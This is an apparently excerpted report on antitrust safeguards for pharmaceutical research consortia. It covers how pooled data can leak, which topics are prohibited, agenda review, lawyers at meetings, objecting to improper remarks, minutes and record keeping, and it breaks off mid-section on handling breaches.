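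With three members and an average of 6, the total is 18. Company A can subtract its own 4 and learn that B and C abandoned 14 between them, but not how many each abandoned. Any company can find the others' total this way, by multiplying the average by the number of contributors and subtracting its own figure. That total becomes less informative as members are added. But if all the companies except one privately share their figures with each other, they can still work out the remaining company's figure.

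Having many contributors does not hide a company's results if that company supplies most of the data. Suppose five companies pool results for 100 compounds, 28 of which damaged kidneys, and company D supplied 90 of the 100. The other ten compounds can account for at most ten of the harmful ones, so between 18 and 28 of D's compounds were harmful. D's rivals can then work out that its failure rate is between 20% and 31%, even if they know nothing about the other companies' results. If D had supplied only 25 of the 100 compounds, any number of them, from none to all 25, could have been harmful.

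The US agencies used to publish numerical limits for this kind of exchange in their policy statements on health care. For information about providers' fees, a third party had to collect the data, which generally had to be more than three months old, according to Health Law Advisor's *DOJ Withdraws Long-Standing Support for Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements in Health Care*. At least five providers had to contribute, and none could account for more than 25% of the result. The results also had to be anonymous and aggregated, according to *DOJ Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Statements* by Faegre Drinker, the firm that runs the IQ Consortium's office. Exchanges that met these conditions fell within a "safety zone", and the agencies would not normally challenge them.

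These limits would have prevented the problems with companies B and D, but they were not designed for drug research. Three months is a long time for a price that changes every week. A clinical trial can take years to plan and run, so a rival may still learn almost everything it wants to know from a three-month-old trial plan. A consortium would do better to wait to share the plan until the company has announced the trial or abandoned the drug.

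Even a convenor that meets all the limits can reveal a company's figure by publishing results too often. If five members have abandoned an average of 6 drugs each, their total is 30. If a sixth company joins and the next report gives an average of 7, the new total is 42, so the newcomer has abandoned 12 unless the other companies' figures have changed. The convenor can prevent this by waiting until several companies have joined before publishing again. It should also check each published figure separately, since only one company in a consortium of ten may work on a particular type of drug.

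The Justice Department withdrew the health care statements on 3 February 2023. Reed Smith's *Department of Justice withdraws long-standing health care policy statements* (2023) lists three, issued in 1993, 1996 and 2011. American Action Forum's *Justice Department Withdraws Health Care Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements* reports that the department considered them out of date and too permissive about sharing information. The FTC withdrew them later that year. No official numerical limits have replaced the old ones. Faegre Drinker advised health care providers to keep using best practices when they share information. The old limits remain a sensible minimum, but a company can no longer rely on them to prevent a lawsuit.

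Sending data through a third party does not make it safe either if rivals can use what comes back to coordinate. Agri Stats, a company that collects and distributes data on the meat industry, recently settled a Justice Department case alleging that it circulated sensitive information that helped meat producers raise prices and cut output. The allegation concerned current business data rather than old laboratory results. The American Action Forum, a think tank, cited the settlement in 2026 as a reason for new guidance.

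Averages would also be poor science for the kidney consortium. To find out whether a urine test works, researchers must compare each animal's reading with the damage to its kidneys, and an average across companies hides that relationship. The convenor's statisticians could analyse the individual records and give members only the conclusions, such as how often the test detects real damage and how often it raises a false alarm. Alternatively, the convenor could release the records without the names of companies and compounds. Members could then check the analysis, but a toxicologist might recognise a rival's drug from the doses and the pattern of injury. The first method is safer for compounds still in development, and the second is easier to defend for long-abandoned drugs.

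Regulators are also interested in this kind of pooling. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for information on an initiative to validate biomarkers by compiling data from several sources, which includes a pilot project on kidney injury caused by drugs. If the FDA held the records, it would be a convenor with no commercial interest in them, but it also decides whether the companies' drugs reach the market.

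## Deciding what may be discussed: prohibited topics and agendas

Even if a convenor handles all the raw data, the members' scientists still have to meet to choose methods and argue about results. A consortium controls what they discuss through a list of topics prohibited at every meeting and an agenda that sets out the topics for each meeting.

### The standard items

Nearly every list begins with the same few subjects:

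- Prices, including discounts and credit terms, because rivals who discuss them may end up fixing them.
- Costs. A company that knows a rival's costs can estimate how far the rival could cut its price.
- Customers and territories, which rivals might divide up instead of competing for them.
- Supply, because companies can push prices up by agreeing to produce less. *Information Collection and Dissemination*, a chapter for lawyers, cites *Hartford-Empire Co. v. United States* (1945), which led to the dissolution of a trade association whose statistical committee had assigned production quotas to its members.
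- Boycotts, in which companies agree not to deal with a particular supplier, customer or competitor.

The sample text in *Association Antitrust Reminders and Meeting Guidelines* includes a request to avoid its topics "whether seriously or in jest". A joke about raising prices can look much like a proposal in somebody's notes.

Some of these items are agreements, such as dividing up territories, which no lawyer could approve. Others are kinds of information, such as costs, which a group can sometimes share lawfully if it takes precautions. ABPI has a separate list for each. Under the first, members may never agree to fix prices, limit supply, divide up a market, boycott anyone or coordinate bids. Under the second, they need advice from ABPI's Legal Director before they exchange information such as one company's costs, suppliers or future plans. The lists overlap because the first also prohibits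 rivals from exchanging information on any subject in it, so a member could read a question about one company's prices as falling under either list.

ABPI also lists subjects that members may generally discuss, as does scienceindustries (2023), the Swiss association for the chemical and drug industries. Both lists include technical issues, but only non-confidential ones. This limit suits a meeting about a new regulation. It may also suit many of the IQ Consortium's working groups, which share "non-competitive best practices" and publish case studies and surveys of common approaches, according to the conference talk *IQ Consortia and Pre-Competitive Information Exchange* (2019). A consortium that pools unpublished study results could hardly work under this limit, so its list must include exceptions for the data its project needs.

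### What a research group has to add

Drug companies compete for years before they have anything to sell. A research group's list therefore needs to cover the pipeline as well as the market:

- The identity of a compound, meaning its name, its structure or the biological target it acts on. Any of these can tell a rival which disease a company is working on and how.
- Decisions to start, pause or stop a trial. A rival that learns of a delay has less reason to hurry.
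- Launch dates, including the order in which a company plans to enter different countries.
- Research budgets, which show how seriously a company takes a programme.
- The choice of suppliers, such as contract laboratories and factories. A large booking can reveal that a trial is about to start, and complaints about a supplier can turn into a boycott.

The list should also prohibit the corresponding agreements. For example, Sanofi tells its staff never to agree with competitors to restrict technical development or the adoption of new technologies. In drug research, that would cover an understanding between two companies that each will drop a programme the other wants to pursue.

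A list of subjects is still rather crude, because the same subject can be harmless in one form and sensitive in another. Sanofi adds a test under which information is competitively sensitive only if it is confidential, could influence competitors' strategy, concerns an identifiable company or product, is precise, and is current or about the future. A company's unannounced decision to stop a trial of a named heart drug next month meets all five conditions. Once the company announces the decision, it is no longer confidential and so fails the test. A remark that "some of our compounds from the 1990s raised liver enzymes" also fails, because the information is too old and too vague.

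Sanofi treats information less than six months old as current, but warns that the right period depends on the type of information. Six months is too short for trial plans, for the same reason that the agencies' old three-month limit was. Whether a plan has been publicly announced is again a better test than its age.

Even a careful list of prohibited topics will leave doubtful cases. Contreras and Vertinsky advise research consortia to prohibit the exchange of information about marketing, product plans and pricing, but concede that in practice the line between general knowledge about a disease and information about a particular drug is unclear. If a company reports that blocking a certain protein doesn't slow a disease, it adds to general knowledge about the disease but also tells its rivals that one of its drugs doesn't work.

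### How the published lists compare

None of the five consortia described earlier has a public list of prohibited topics, but one is available from another research group that includes drug companies, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI). HESI is a non-profit that brings together scientists from companies, universities and governments to work on problems such as chemical safety. It began in 1989 as a branch of the International Life Sciences Institute (ILSI). A document from HESI (2020) contains ILSI's antitrust statement and a list of HESI's trustees for 2013, who included people from Pfizer, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and several other drug companies.

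The table shows which subjects each list mentions. A "yes" for ABPI includes subjects that members may discuss after taking legal advice, and a "yes" for Sanofi includes information the company considers usually sensitive.

| Subject | ILSI statement (HESI) | Innovative Medicines Canada | ABPI | Sanofi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dividing customers or territories | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
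| Supply or output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Boycotts | Yes | Suppliers only | Yes | Yes |
| Wages | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Future plans in general | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research programmes and trial plans | No | No | No | Yes |
| Product launches | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unpublished safety information | No | No | No | Yes |

ILSI's statement is the only one of the four written for scientific meetings, but it is the least relevant to drug pipelines. Its six prohibitions cover prices, territories and customers, boycotts, costs, coercing members to adopt a programme, and solving problems that affect only one member or a small group. It doesn't mention compounds, trials or launches. One reason may be that ILSI's groups also worked on food and chemicals, and HESI's trustees included people from Coca-Cola and Exxon Mobil. However, the statement encourages members to review "industrial activities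 and problems" that affect public health, which a toxicologist could easily take as permission to discuss a drug that had just caused a liver injury.

A scientist would apply the Canadian and British associations' items on future plans to the pipeline only if they considered next year's trial a business plan. Sanofi's wording is much clearer, though it does not list compound identity or research budgets separately either.

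The *ISTO Antitrust Guidelines* (2016) of IEEE-ISTO, which hosts technology consortia, prohibit discussion of a member's "unannounced product development" at meetings. In a drug consortium, this phrase would cover most of the members' pipelines. But it might also stop members from discussing safety data on unannounced compounds, which could be much of what they had joined to share.

### Drafting and reviewing the agenda

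Published policies give little detail on who writes the agenda. ABPI puts one of its representatives in charge of compliance at each meeting but does not specify who drafts the items. In a research consortium, the scientific chair could propose items, the convenor's staff could write them out, and antitrust counsel could review the draft. The drafter can check each item against the approved project plan, since an item unrelated to the plan probably doesn't belong on the agenda.

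Counsel should see the slides as well as the presentation titles, because a title like "Update on liver findings" might refer to a published paper or to a trial that a company stopped last week. A more useful title would specify the form of the data, such as "Enzyme readings from coded samples, with no company or compound names".

Each member's own lawyers can act as a second check. Sanofi tells its employees not to attend a meeting if the organisers refuse to provide an agenda. Employees must ask the organisers to remove any clearly anticompetitive item, and to explain any that merely looks suspicious, such as a "forward strategy discussion". They also report both kinds of item to Sanofi's lawyers. For particularly sensitive subjects, they should consider asking for a competition lawyer to attend. WBCSD (2019), a business association concerned with sustainability, also uses the agenda to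 decide whether to invite a competition lawyer.

These checks take time, but ABPI and Innovative Medicines Canada require only that the agenda go out in advance, without giving a number of days. Under its *Anti-Trust Guidelines*, the Kantara Initiative, a digital identity group, sends committee members a draft agenda with each meeting notice. For a consortium of ten drug companies, two weeks' notice seems reasonable. The companies' lawyers could object in the first week, and the convenor could send a corrected version in the second. A meeting with no new data might need less notice.

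Policies differ most on how to handle new agenda items. The American Seed Trade Association's *Anti-Trust Statement* lets a group adopt its agenda "with any changes" at the start of the meeting, after which members must keep to it. This is convenient, but nobody outside the meeting can review the additions. Innovative Medicines Canada says discussion should not "generally" go beyond the agenda, which allows for exceptions. Sanofi tells its employees to suggest a separate meeting for the extra subject.

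The International Trademark Association's (INTA) *Industry Group Competition Law Compliance Policy* has the strictest rule, requiring a complete list of topics and forbidding an "any other business" item. It does not explain the ban, but there are good reasons for it. A lawyer cannot review an unnamed topic, and a company cannot decide whether to send someone to discuss it. If an investigator later asks why several rivals changed their plans after a meeting, an agenda that ends with "any other business" will not help them show that they did not discuss those plans.

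The ban on off-agenda discussion can keep a scientist from raising an urgent and lawful point. To reduce this problem, a consortium can let counsel approve a new item in writing, even during a break, as long as the convenor adds it to the agenda before the discussion starts. The company running a trial has to report serious new dangers to participants to the regulator, and shouldn't wait for a consortium meeting to do so.

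### A two-hour meeting on a liver test

Suppose eight drug companies are jointly studying a blood test for liver damage. Doctors usually measure an enzyme called ALT, but its level can also rise after a muscle injury. The companies hope to distinguish liver damage from muscle injury by measuring a second enzyme, which muscle hardly contains. The chair proposes eight items for a two-hour meeting, and counsel sorts them before the agenda goes out.

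| Item as proposed | Minutes | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Why laboratories get different readings from the same coded samples | 20 | Free to discuss | It concerns the method, and the samples reveal nobody's drug |
| 2. Published studies of the enzyme after muscle injury | 10 | Free to discuss | The information is already public |
| 3. Combined results of the members' animal studies | 25 | Counsel first | A figure based on few contributors could reveal one company's results |
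| 4. Company C presents data from a failed compound | 20 | Counsel first | The data are useful, but the failure may be secret |
| 5. The enzyme level at which trials should stop giving a drug | 20 | Counsel first | A recommendation is acceptable, but a binding agreement may not be |
| 6. Choosing a contract laboratory for the joint study | 10 | Counsel first | The group needs a supplier, but members could reveal their own arrangements or start a boycott |
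| 7. Each member's budget for liver safety next year | 5 | Barred | The project doesn't need it, and it shows each company's priorities |
| 8. Each member names the coming trials in which it will use the test | 10 | Barred | It reveals which trials rivals are about to start |

Company C's failed compound is the hardest case. If C has publicly announced the failure and the reason for it, its scientist can repeat what C announced. Otherwise, the statement "these data come from a compound we dropped in March" meets all five of Sanofi's conditions. A rival with a similar drug would learn that it had one fewer competitor, and perhaps that its own drug was at risk.

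Counsel should then ask what the other scientists need to know to judge the test. They need the doses, the enzyme readings and the damage seen under the microscope. They don't need the compound's name, its intended use or the date C gave up on it. They usually don't need to know that it failed either, because a compound that injures the liver is useful for testing the enzyme whether or not C is still developing it. C can send the data to the convenor, whose statistician presents them as "compound 17", since a presentation by C's own scientist would reveal whose compound it is.

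A scientist may then ask how compound 17 damages the liver. If it blocks the pump that moves bile out of liver cells, the answer reveals little, because many unrelated drugs do this by accident. But if the damage comes from the drug's intended target, naming the mechanism could identify the programme. Counsel should agree on an answer with C before the meeting and give it to the presenter.

The follow-up question can be riskier. Scientists naturally ask, "Has anyone else seen this?", but anyone who says yes tells rivals something about their own company's pipeline. Members can instead send their answers to the convenor after the meeting, and the convenor can report how many have seen the effect, if the number doesn't reveal which members they are.

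If C's scientist mentions the failure anyway, the chair has to stop the discussion at once to protect the other companies as well as C. Under EU guidance, a company that merely receives a rival's sensitive information may also be at risk and should explicitly distance itself from the disclosure, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *When Talking Things Through Is the Problem, Not the Solution* (2024).

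Item 5 involves an agreement as well as information. Researchers and regulators would benefit from knowing the enzyme level at which injury becomes likely, and the group can recommend a level. Each company must remain free to choose a higher or lower level for its own trials, as Sanofi requires for any standard. If the members promised one another not to be more cautious than the recommendation, their agreement would resemble the one for which the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW. Counsel could approve the item under a new title, such as "Evidence for a recommended level".

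For item 6, the convenor can invite laboratories to bid, then present the bids with its own assessment. Members may discuss which laboratory suits the joint study. They should not tell each other which laboratories they use for their own drugs or what they pay, and they must not agree to avoid the losing bidders in future.

The convenor deletes items 7 and 8, which frees 15 minutes. The chair probably proposed item 8 to find out whether companies would trust the test in practice. The group could use the time to discuss what further evidence a company would need before using the test, without anyone mentioning a trial.

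If counsel had used only ILSI's statement, both deleted items would have stayed on the agenda. A research budget is not a cost of production, distribution or marketing, and the statement does not mention trials. The rule against solving one member's problems might have excluded item 4, but only if the aim was to help C understand its failure. C could still have named the compound while contributing its data.

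### Whether broad lists stop useful sharing

Scientists have good reason to complain about broad lists. Failures are some of the most valuable information drug companies could share, since a rival that knows how one compound injured the liver can check for the same problem before giving a similar compound to volunteers. A scientist told that anything confidential is off limits may keep quiet about them. According to the National Academies' summary of the 2011 workshop on cancer drugs, Bernard Munos called lawyers' caution about sharing "pennywise and pound foolish". He was talking about intellectual property, but an overcautious antitrust list could have the same effect. Contreras and Vertinsky also accept that a collaboration may achieve its benefits only if companies share information that affects their decisions about products.

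It is hard to tell how often antitrust worries prevent useful work. The official guidelines of 2000 suggested that enforcement might deter beneficial collaborations. The American Antitrust Institute, which favours strong enforcement, objected in its *AAI Comments on Revised Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (2026) that this was unsupported speculation and asked the agencies to leave it out of any new version. That criticism is fair, but it concerns government enforcement. A company's own lawyers can block a useful discussion that no agency would have objected to, and such cases are rarely made public.

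Much of the problem comes from wording such as the last item on ABPI's list, which covers any other matter that a company would generally regard as confidential. That would include nearly all unpublished laboratory data. ABPI's members can ask for legal advice first, but a flat ban in the same words would stop the liver project. A narrower rule could prohibit members from disclosing the identity, status or timetable of any compound that is not public, and expressly allow them to share toxicity data in the coded form set out in the project plan. *Information Collection and Dissemination* quotes the 2000 guidelines, which recognised that sharing information is "often reasonably necessary" for a collaboration to achieve its benefits. The agencies have withdrawn those guidelines, but courts can still consider that argument under the rule of reason.

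If the details are sensitive, members can pool them through the convenor, unless so few companies work on the disease that everyone can guess which company each compound belongs to.

The law professors Contreras and Vertinsky describe two hypothetical groups that share data on failed drugs. In the first, three companies that account for 75% of the industry's spending on a biological treatment for a rare lung cancer exchange old trial data and agree on which approaches to pursue. They keep the results to themselves and exclude two smaller rivals. In the second, six companies share data on failed Alzheimer's drugs with anyone who joins and accepts the same terms. Contreras and Vertinsky think the first group would probably raise antitrust concerns. They are more favourable to the second because it might lead companies to try more approaches, although small firms might have to give up valuable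 data to join.

Better wording would not solve the lung cancer group's problem, because its members intend to pursue fewer approaches. The Alzheimer's group's problem is that a code hiding a drug's identity would also hide which target it acted on, which is often the useful fact when a drug has failed to work. With a liver test, by contrast, scientists lose little if the convenor hides a compound's identity. The company could publish the failure instead. Its rivals would still learn about its pipeline, but so would everyone else, and consortium members would have no advantage over companies outside it.

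## Running the meeting: lawyers, objections and minutes

Counsel can review the agenda and slides days in advance, but not what a scientist will say in answer to a question. The convenor therefore depends on the people at the meeting to notice a risky remark, stop the discussion and record what happened.

### The opening statement

Many groups begin meetings by having someone read a short antitrust statement aloud. IPEC-Americas, which represents companies that make and use the inactive ingredients in medicines, has a strict version of this practice. Under its *Antitrust and Policy Statements*, the chair or a substitute must read the statement at the start of every meeting, including online ones, and the minutes must record the reading. The statement takes about three minutes to read. It covers the penalties for breaking the law and the subjects to avoid, and includes an instruction to leave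 the room if others discuss those subjects.

At Innovative Medicines Canada, members hear a statement that they must not take part in any communication or agreement that might raise concerns under Canadian law, and that they are responsible for their own contacts outside the formal meetings. The statement does not list prohibited topics, but the association also hands out its full rules, which do.

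These statements are modestly useful. Newcomers learn the rules before they speak, and a junior scientist may find it easier to interrupt a senior one if the chair has just reminded everyone of the law. But a statement cannot make an unlawful discussion lawful. If members go on to compare launch dates, the minutes will show that they had just heard the warning.

People who hear the same antitrust statement every month will probably stop listening, and a statement about prices is little help to a toxicologist. The chair could take ten seconds to add a sentence that covers the most likely mistake in that day's work, such as "All today's samples are coded, so please don't mention the name, status or timetable of any compound."

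In *Potential Pro-Competitive and Anticompetitive Aspects of Trade/Business Associations* (2007), a paper it submitted to the OECD, the US government considered a policy statement only a beginning and also recommended in-person training by a knowledgeable lawyer, with case studies. The IQ Consortium required all its participants to attend training every year, according to its *IQ Antitrust Compliance Training* (2016). Its outside antitrust counsel gave a 30-minute presentation and then took questions. Scientists can raise doubtful cases at such a session, which is awkward to do when competitors are waiting for a meeting to start.

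### Whether a lawyer attends

Many trade associations require their antitrust lawyer to attend every meeting, according to *Keys to Compliance*, a guide for company lawyers (Bester and Macy, 2019). The law firm McDonald Hopkins, in *Safeguards to ensure antitrust compliance at trade association meetings*, advises having experienced antitrust counsel present or, at a minimum, trained staff. Law firms have an interest in recommending lawyers, but the US government, which does not, also advised in a paper for the OECD that the lawyer in charge of an association's compliance programme should attend its meetings.

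Other groups use lawyers more sparingly. The Business Group on Health may provide a lawyer to review or attend sensitive meetings, according to its *Antitrust Compliance Policy*. Innovative Medicines Canada expects one of its representatives to be present, makes the chair responsible for compliance if none can attend, and consults a lawyer when a problem arises. Some groups have a lawyer but no published rule on when to use one. HESI, for example, listed a legal counsel among its staff in 2013, but the antitrust statement it used does not mention lawyers, objections or minutes.

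Cost is the main reason not to send a lawyer to every meeting. A consortium with twenty working groups that each meet monthly for two hours holds 240 meetings a year. If an outside antitrust lawyer charges $800 an hour, attends every meeting and spends another hour on each one's agenda, slides and minutes, the cost is $2,400 per meeting, or $576,000 a year.

| Arrangement | Lawyer's hours per year | Cost per year |
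|---|---|---|
| Lawyer attends all 240 meetings | 720 | $576,000 |
| Lawyer attends the 24 most sensitive and reads the papers for the other 216 | 288 | $230,400 |
| Lawyer is on call and spends half an hour on a question from one meeting in ten | 12 | $9,600 |

If ten companies share the bill, full attendance costs each of them $57,600 a year. That is small compared with a drug company's research budget, but it may be a lot for a non-profit convenor. A salaried lawyer could be cheaper, since 720 hours is less than half a working year, but could not cover two meetings held at the same time.

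Under the second arrangement, the lawyer spends three-quarters of their time reading. Trained staff could read the papers first and send the lawyer only the doubtful ones. If they sent a quarter of the papers, the cost would fall to about $100,000.

The total also depends on how often groups meet. At Rx-360 (2025), a drug supply chain safety consortium, the group on cargo theft and transport meets every two weeks and the audit group meets quarterly. At $2,400 a meeting, a lawyer would cost $62,400 a year for the first and $9,600 for the second. BioPharm International counted more than 90 working groups at the IQ Consortium. If they all met monthly, having a lawyer at every meeting would cost about $2.6 million a year, or roughly $65,000 for each of the consortium's nearly 40 members.

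For most consortia, the middle arrangement seems the best value. A lawyer adds little to a discussion of published papers, but should attend when members present unpublished data or choose a supplier. A lawyer should also attend a group's first few meetings, before its chair has experience of the rules.

### What the lawyer can and cannot do

The convenor normally supplies the lawyer and is that lawyer's client. The lawyer wants the meeting to be lawful but does not advise a member company on whether its scientist should walk out, so the scientist has to call the company's own lawyer about that. A consortium could save money by having the members' in-house lawyers take turns, but the saving is not worth it because the lawyer on duty would work for one of the rivals and would hear any secret disclosed by mistake.

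Counsel also needs the authority to stop a discussion. IEEE-ISTO's rules make its staff, officers and expert group chairs responsible for ending a risky discussion and, if necessary, the whole meeting. At ABPI, its representative or any worried participant asks the chair to suspend the discussion. Neither set of rules expressly gives a lawyer the power to stop it. Most chairs would probably follow legal advice, but one who had proposed the topic might want to finish it first. A consortium can prevent a dispute with the chair by adopting a rule that discussion stops when counsel asks and resumes only when counsel agrees.

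A lawyer without scientific training will miss some disclosures. Under international guidelines, a company generally needs results from a nine-month study in dogs or another non-rodent before it gives a drug to people for more than six months. A toxicologist who remarks that "our nine-month dog study starts in May" therefore tells rivals that the company is preparing for long trials, and roughly when they could begin. A remark that a two-year cancer study in rats is about to finish tells them that an application for approval may be close. A lawyer listening for prices and customers could easily overlook both remarks.

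The convenor can reduce this problem by seating one of its own scientists next to counsel, or by having a scientist explain to counsel beforehand what such remarks would reveal. This also helps keep a nervous lawyer from stopping a harmless comparison of old compounds.

Regulators often attend research consortium meetings, but they do not replace a lawyer. IPEC-Americas reminds its members that meeting with government officials may not protect them from antitrust liability.

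### Objecting and leaving

Suppose the kidney consortium is discussing coded samples when company D's scientist mentions that D will stop its heart-drug trial in June. Company B has a similar drug. Bester and Macy recommend steps that B's scientist could follow:

1. Say aloud that the discussion has left the agenda and entered a risky area.
2. Ask the group to pause, and get advice from a lawyer if one is there.
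3. If no advice is available and the discussion continues, leave the room and announce why.
4. Ask for the minutes to show the departure.
5. Call B's own lawyer immediately, and keep a record of these steps.

Groups differ on when to stop a discussion. Innovative Medicines Canada ends discussion of a topic as soon as any participant is unsure whether its rules prohibit it, and asks for a prompt report to its lawyers if the group may already have discussed a prohibited topic. This is a good rule for scientists, who can recognise an uncomfortable subject more easily than an unlawful one. *Standard-setting organizations can be risky business* (2013), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, advises companies that a representative should dissent explicitly from any action that seems improper, and consider leaving at once if a discussion or action is improper.

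Stating the reason aloud matters because people may also leave silently for unrelated reasons, such as catching a train. In an online meeting, a departure looks the same as a lost connection, so the scientist should both say the reason and type it into the chat.

Objecting is harder than these instructions suggest. A young toxicologist may have to interrupt a famous one whose company she would like to join. The convenor's staff have less to lose, so they or the chair should object first, and members should have to object only if neither does.

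In the European Union, silence can make a company a party to the violation. In *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a case about cement makers, the Court of Justice held that a company that attends a meeting where rivals reach an unlawful agreement, and does not openly oppose it, has to show that it told the others it was there in a different spirit. The court reasoned that silence encourages the others, because they will expect the company to go along. In *T-Mobile Netherlands*, the 2009 case on single meetings, the court also applied a presumption that companies which coordinate and stay in the market use what they learned from each other.

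If B's scientist says nothing about the June date and B then slows its own heart drug, B may therefore have to prove that the remark did not influence its decision. In Britain, the ABPI warns members that sitting through an anticompetitive discussion without objecting can be illegal.

American plaintiffs have a harder task because they must prove an agreement, but B's silence followed by a change of plan would be useful evidence for them. Leaving quietly also gives a company little protection under US law. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a company can show it withdrew from a conspiracy through acts that conflict with the conspiracy's aim, if it communicates them in a way reasonably calculated to reach the other members. Announcing the departure comes much closer to meeting that test.

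### What the minutes should contain

Groups differ in who records and approves the minutes. At the Business Group on Health, a staff member documents meetings and keeps the records. ABPI sends the minutes to the group and to its own representative for approval. Under the Chlorine Institute's *Antitrust Guidelines for CI Meetings* (2025), a lawyer approves the minutes of potentially sensitive meetings before anyone distributes them.

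The organizations also differ on how much detail minutes should include. The Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP, 2023) asks for minutes that properly reflect the actions taken. IEEE-ISTO also wants the reasons for each action and, where appropriate, any other relevant discussion. McDonald Hopkins recommends a concise account of the discussions. Lawyers often prefer short minutes because extra detail gives an opponent more to quote.

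But minutes can be too short to be useful. Davis Wright Tremaine explain that good minutes show what a group considered and, by implication, what it did not. Suppose three members of the kidney consortium drop similar drugs within a few months of a meeting, and the minutes say only "The group discussed kidney findings." The members could have agreed to drop the drugs at that meeting, or they could have discussed only the science. A more useful entry would be: "The convenor's statistician compared readings from 40 coded samples. Laboratory 3's were about 15% higher than the rest. The group agreed to repeat the test with samples stored at a lower temperature." This leaves less room for suspicion because it shows how the group spent its time and can be checked against the slides.

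If somebody objects to a discussion, the minutes should record who objected, when the discussion stopped and who left, but not the confidential information itself. Writing "company D will stop its trial in June" in the minutes would disclose the plan to every member, including those who missed the meeting. The minutes could instead refer to "one company's unpublished trial plans", and counsel could keep the details in a separate note.

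Counsel should review the minutes to correct mistakes and remove secrets, but must not delete all trace of an improper discussion. Doing so would make the minutes false, and the deception might fail anyway, since Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies' representatives to keep their own records of what they did. Some cartels have written false minutes, so investigators do not simply trust records that look proper. The US government's paper for the OECD warned lawyers that official agendas and minutes may be a cover for collusion.

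The same paper recommended checking whether attendees' jobs match the meeting's purpose. The minutes should therefore list job titles as well as names. For example, a sales director's presence at a meeting on kidney tests would need an explanation.

CIOMS, an international council for the medical sciences, publishes some of its minutes online. The minutes of an April 2025 meeting on AI in drug-safety monitoring include a summary, an account of the discussion and a list of participants (CIOMS, 2025). A group that expects to publish its minutes has a good reason to keep secrets out of them, but publishing minutes would be difficult for a consortium that discusses unpublished data at most meetings.

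AI software can now write the first draft of the minutes. Since August 2026, IPEC-Americas has let only its own staff use AI transcription tools, and only for meetings of its standing committees. It bans recordings and requires unrecognised AI tools to be removed from the meeting. The chair receives an AI summary to supplement handwritten notes, and staff then delete the transcript. If anyone objects to the software, a person takes notes instead. These rules prevent companies from each keeping their own transcript with different errors. However, the deleted transcript might have been the best proof that nobody mentioned a trial date.

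### How long to keep records, and who can demand them

The meeting rules of ABPI, Innovative Medicines Canada and IEEE-ISTO do not set a period for keeping minutes. The time limits for legal action are a rough guide to how long to keep them. In the United States, private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue for antitrust damages, and prosecutors have five years to bring criminal charges. Concealment can extend the first period, and neither may start while a conspiracy continues. Drugs take many years to reach the market, so the effects of a meeting may appear long afterwards. A sensible policy would be to keep the final minutes, agendas and slides for the life of the consortium and several years beyond.

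The consortium can delete rough notes and transcripts sooner if it does so on a fixed schedule. Once it reasonably expects a lawsuit or an investigation, it has to stop deleting anything relevant.

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A lawyer's presence does not protect a meeting from this. Attorney–client privilege lets a client withhold confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. A comparison of kidney readings is not such a communication, even if a lawyer is in the room or the minutes are marked "privileged". In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court made clear that privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. A scientist can therefore be asked what D said about June, even after telling a lawyer about it.

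Legal advice may not stay privileged if counsel gives it in front of several companies, because privilege usually depends on confidentiality. US courts make an exception for parties with a common legal interest, but rivals who share only a research project may not qualify. Counsel should give detailed advice to the convenor in private, and the minutes can simply record that counsel advised the group to drop the subject.

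Privilege is narrower still in European Commission investigations. It does not cover advice from a company's in-house lawyers, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), and it generally does not cover advice from lawyers qualified only in the United States. An American consortium with European members should therefore be careful about what its counsel puts in writing.

### Dinners, corridors and chat groups

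According to the US government's paper for the OECD, trade association members who fix prices or divide a market are more likely to do so in separate sessions alongside a meeting than in the meeting itself. Most published rules cover such contacts. IEEE-ISTO's rules include social gatherings connected with its meetings, AMP's include informal contact between members, and IPEC-Americas' include telephone calls and email. But a dinner has no agenda or minutes, and usually no lawyer, so the organisers rely almost entirely on the guests to follow the rules.

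A convenor can still monitor the events it organises by seating staff among the guests at dinner and giving each small-group session a leader and a note-taker, like the main meeting. Holding routine meetings online avoids conversations at the hotel bar, but makes it easier for participants to message each other privately during the meeting.

The rules should let members discuss the project's methods privately, apply the usual list of prohibited topics to those conversations, and ask members to tell the convenor's counsel if one strays into a prohibited topic. A ban on all private contact would be unrealistic, because scientists in the same field know each other from universities and conferences, and two laboratories that get different readings from the same sample need to call each other.

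Chat groups are as informal as a corridor conversation, but they leave a written record, and one careless message can reach twenty rivals at once, including some who never reply. The Court of Justice considered a similar situation in *Eturas* (2016). The operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The court held that sending the message did not in itself prove that an agency knew of it. But agencies that did know could be presumed to have taken part unless they publicly distanced themselves, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence, such as regularly giving bigger discounts. A scientist who reads a rival's trial date in a chat group should therefore object in the same chat and then call a lawyer.

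Disappearing messages don't solve the problem, because a court can hold the deletions against a company. Google let many of its employees' chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours, even while Epic Games was suing it over its app store. In 2023 the judge found that Google had failed to preserve evidence and told the jury it could infer that the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. If consortium members want to chat between meetings, the consortium can give them an official channel that includes someone from the convenor's staff and prevents anyone from deleting messages.

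## Breaches: what the rules require and what is on record

When company B's scientist objects to the remark about D's heart-drug trial, the chair of the kidney consortium can end the discussion, but everyone in the room now knows that D will stop the trial in June. Published rules are fairly clear about what should happen in the next few minutes, but much vaguer about what should happen in the following weeks.

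### After a slip

Under the rules of both ABPI and Innovative Medicines Canada, the first steps are to stop discussing the topic and consult a lawyer. In Switzerland, scienceindustries' *Competition law guidelines for associations* (2011, revised 2023) require participants to tell the chair, and to leave if the discussion continues. The minutes must record the request to stop and anyone leaving. Innovation to Impact (2018), a partnership that promotes new products against disease-carrying insects, makes each participant responsible for objecting and for actively distancing themselves from the discussion.

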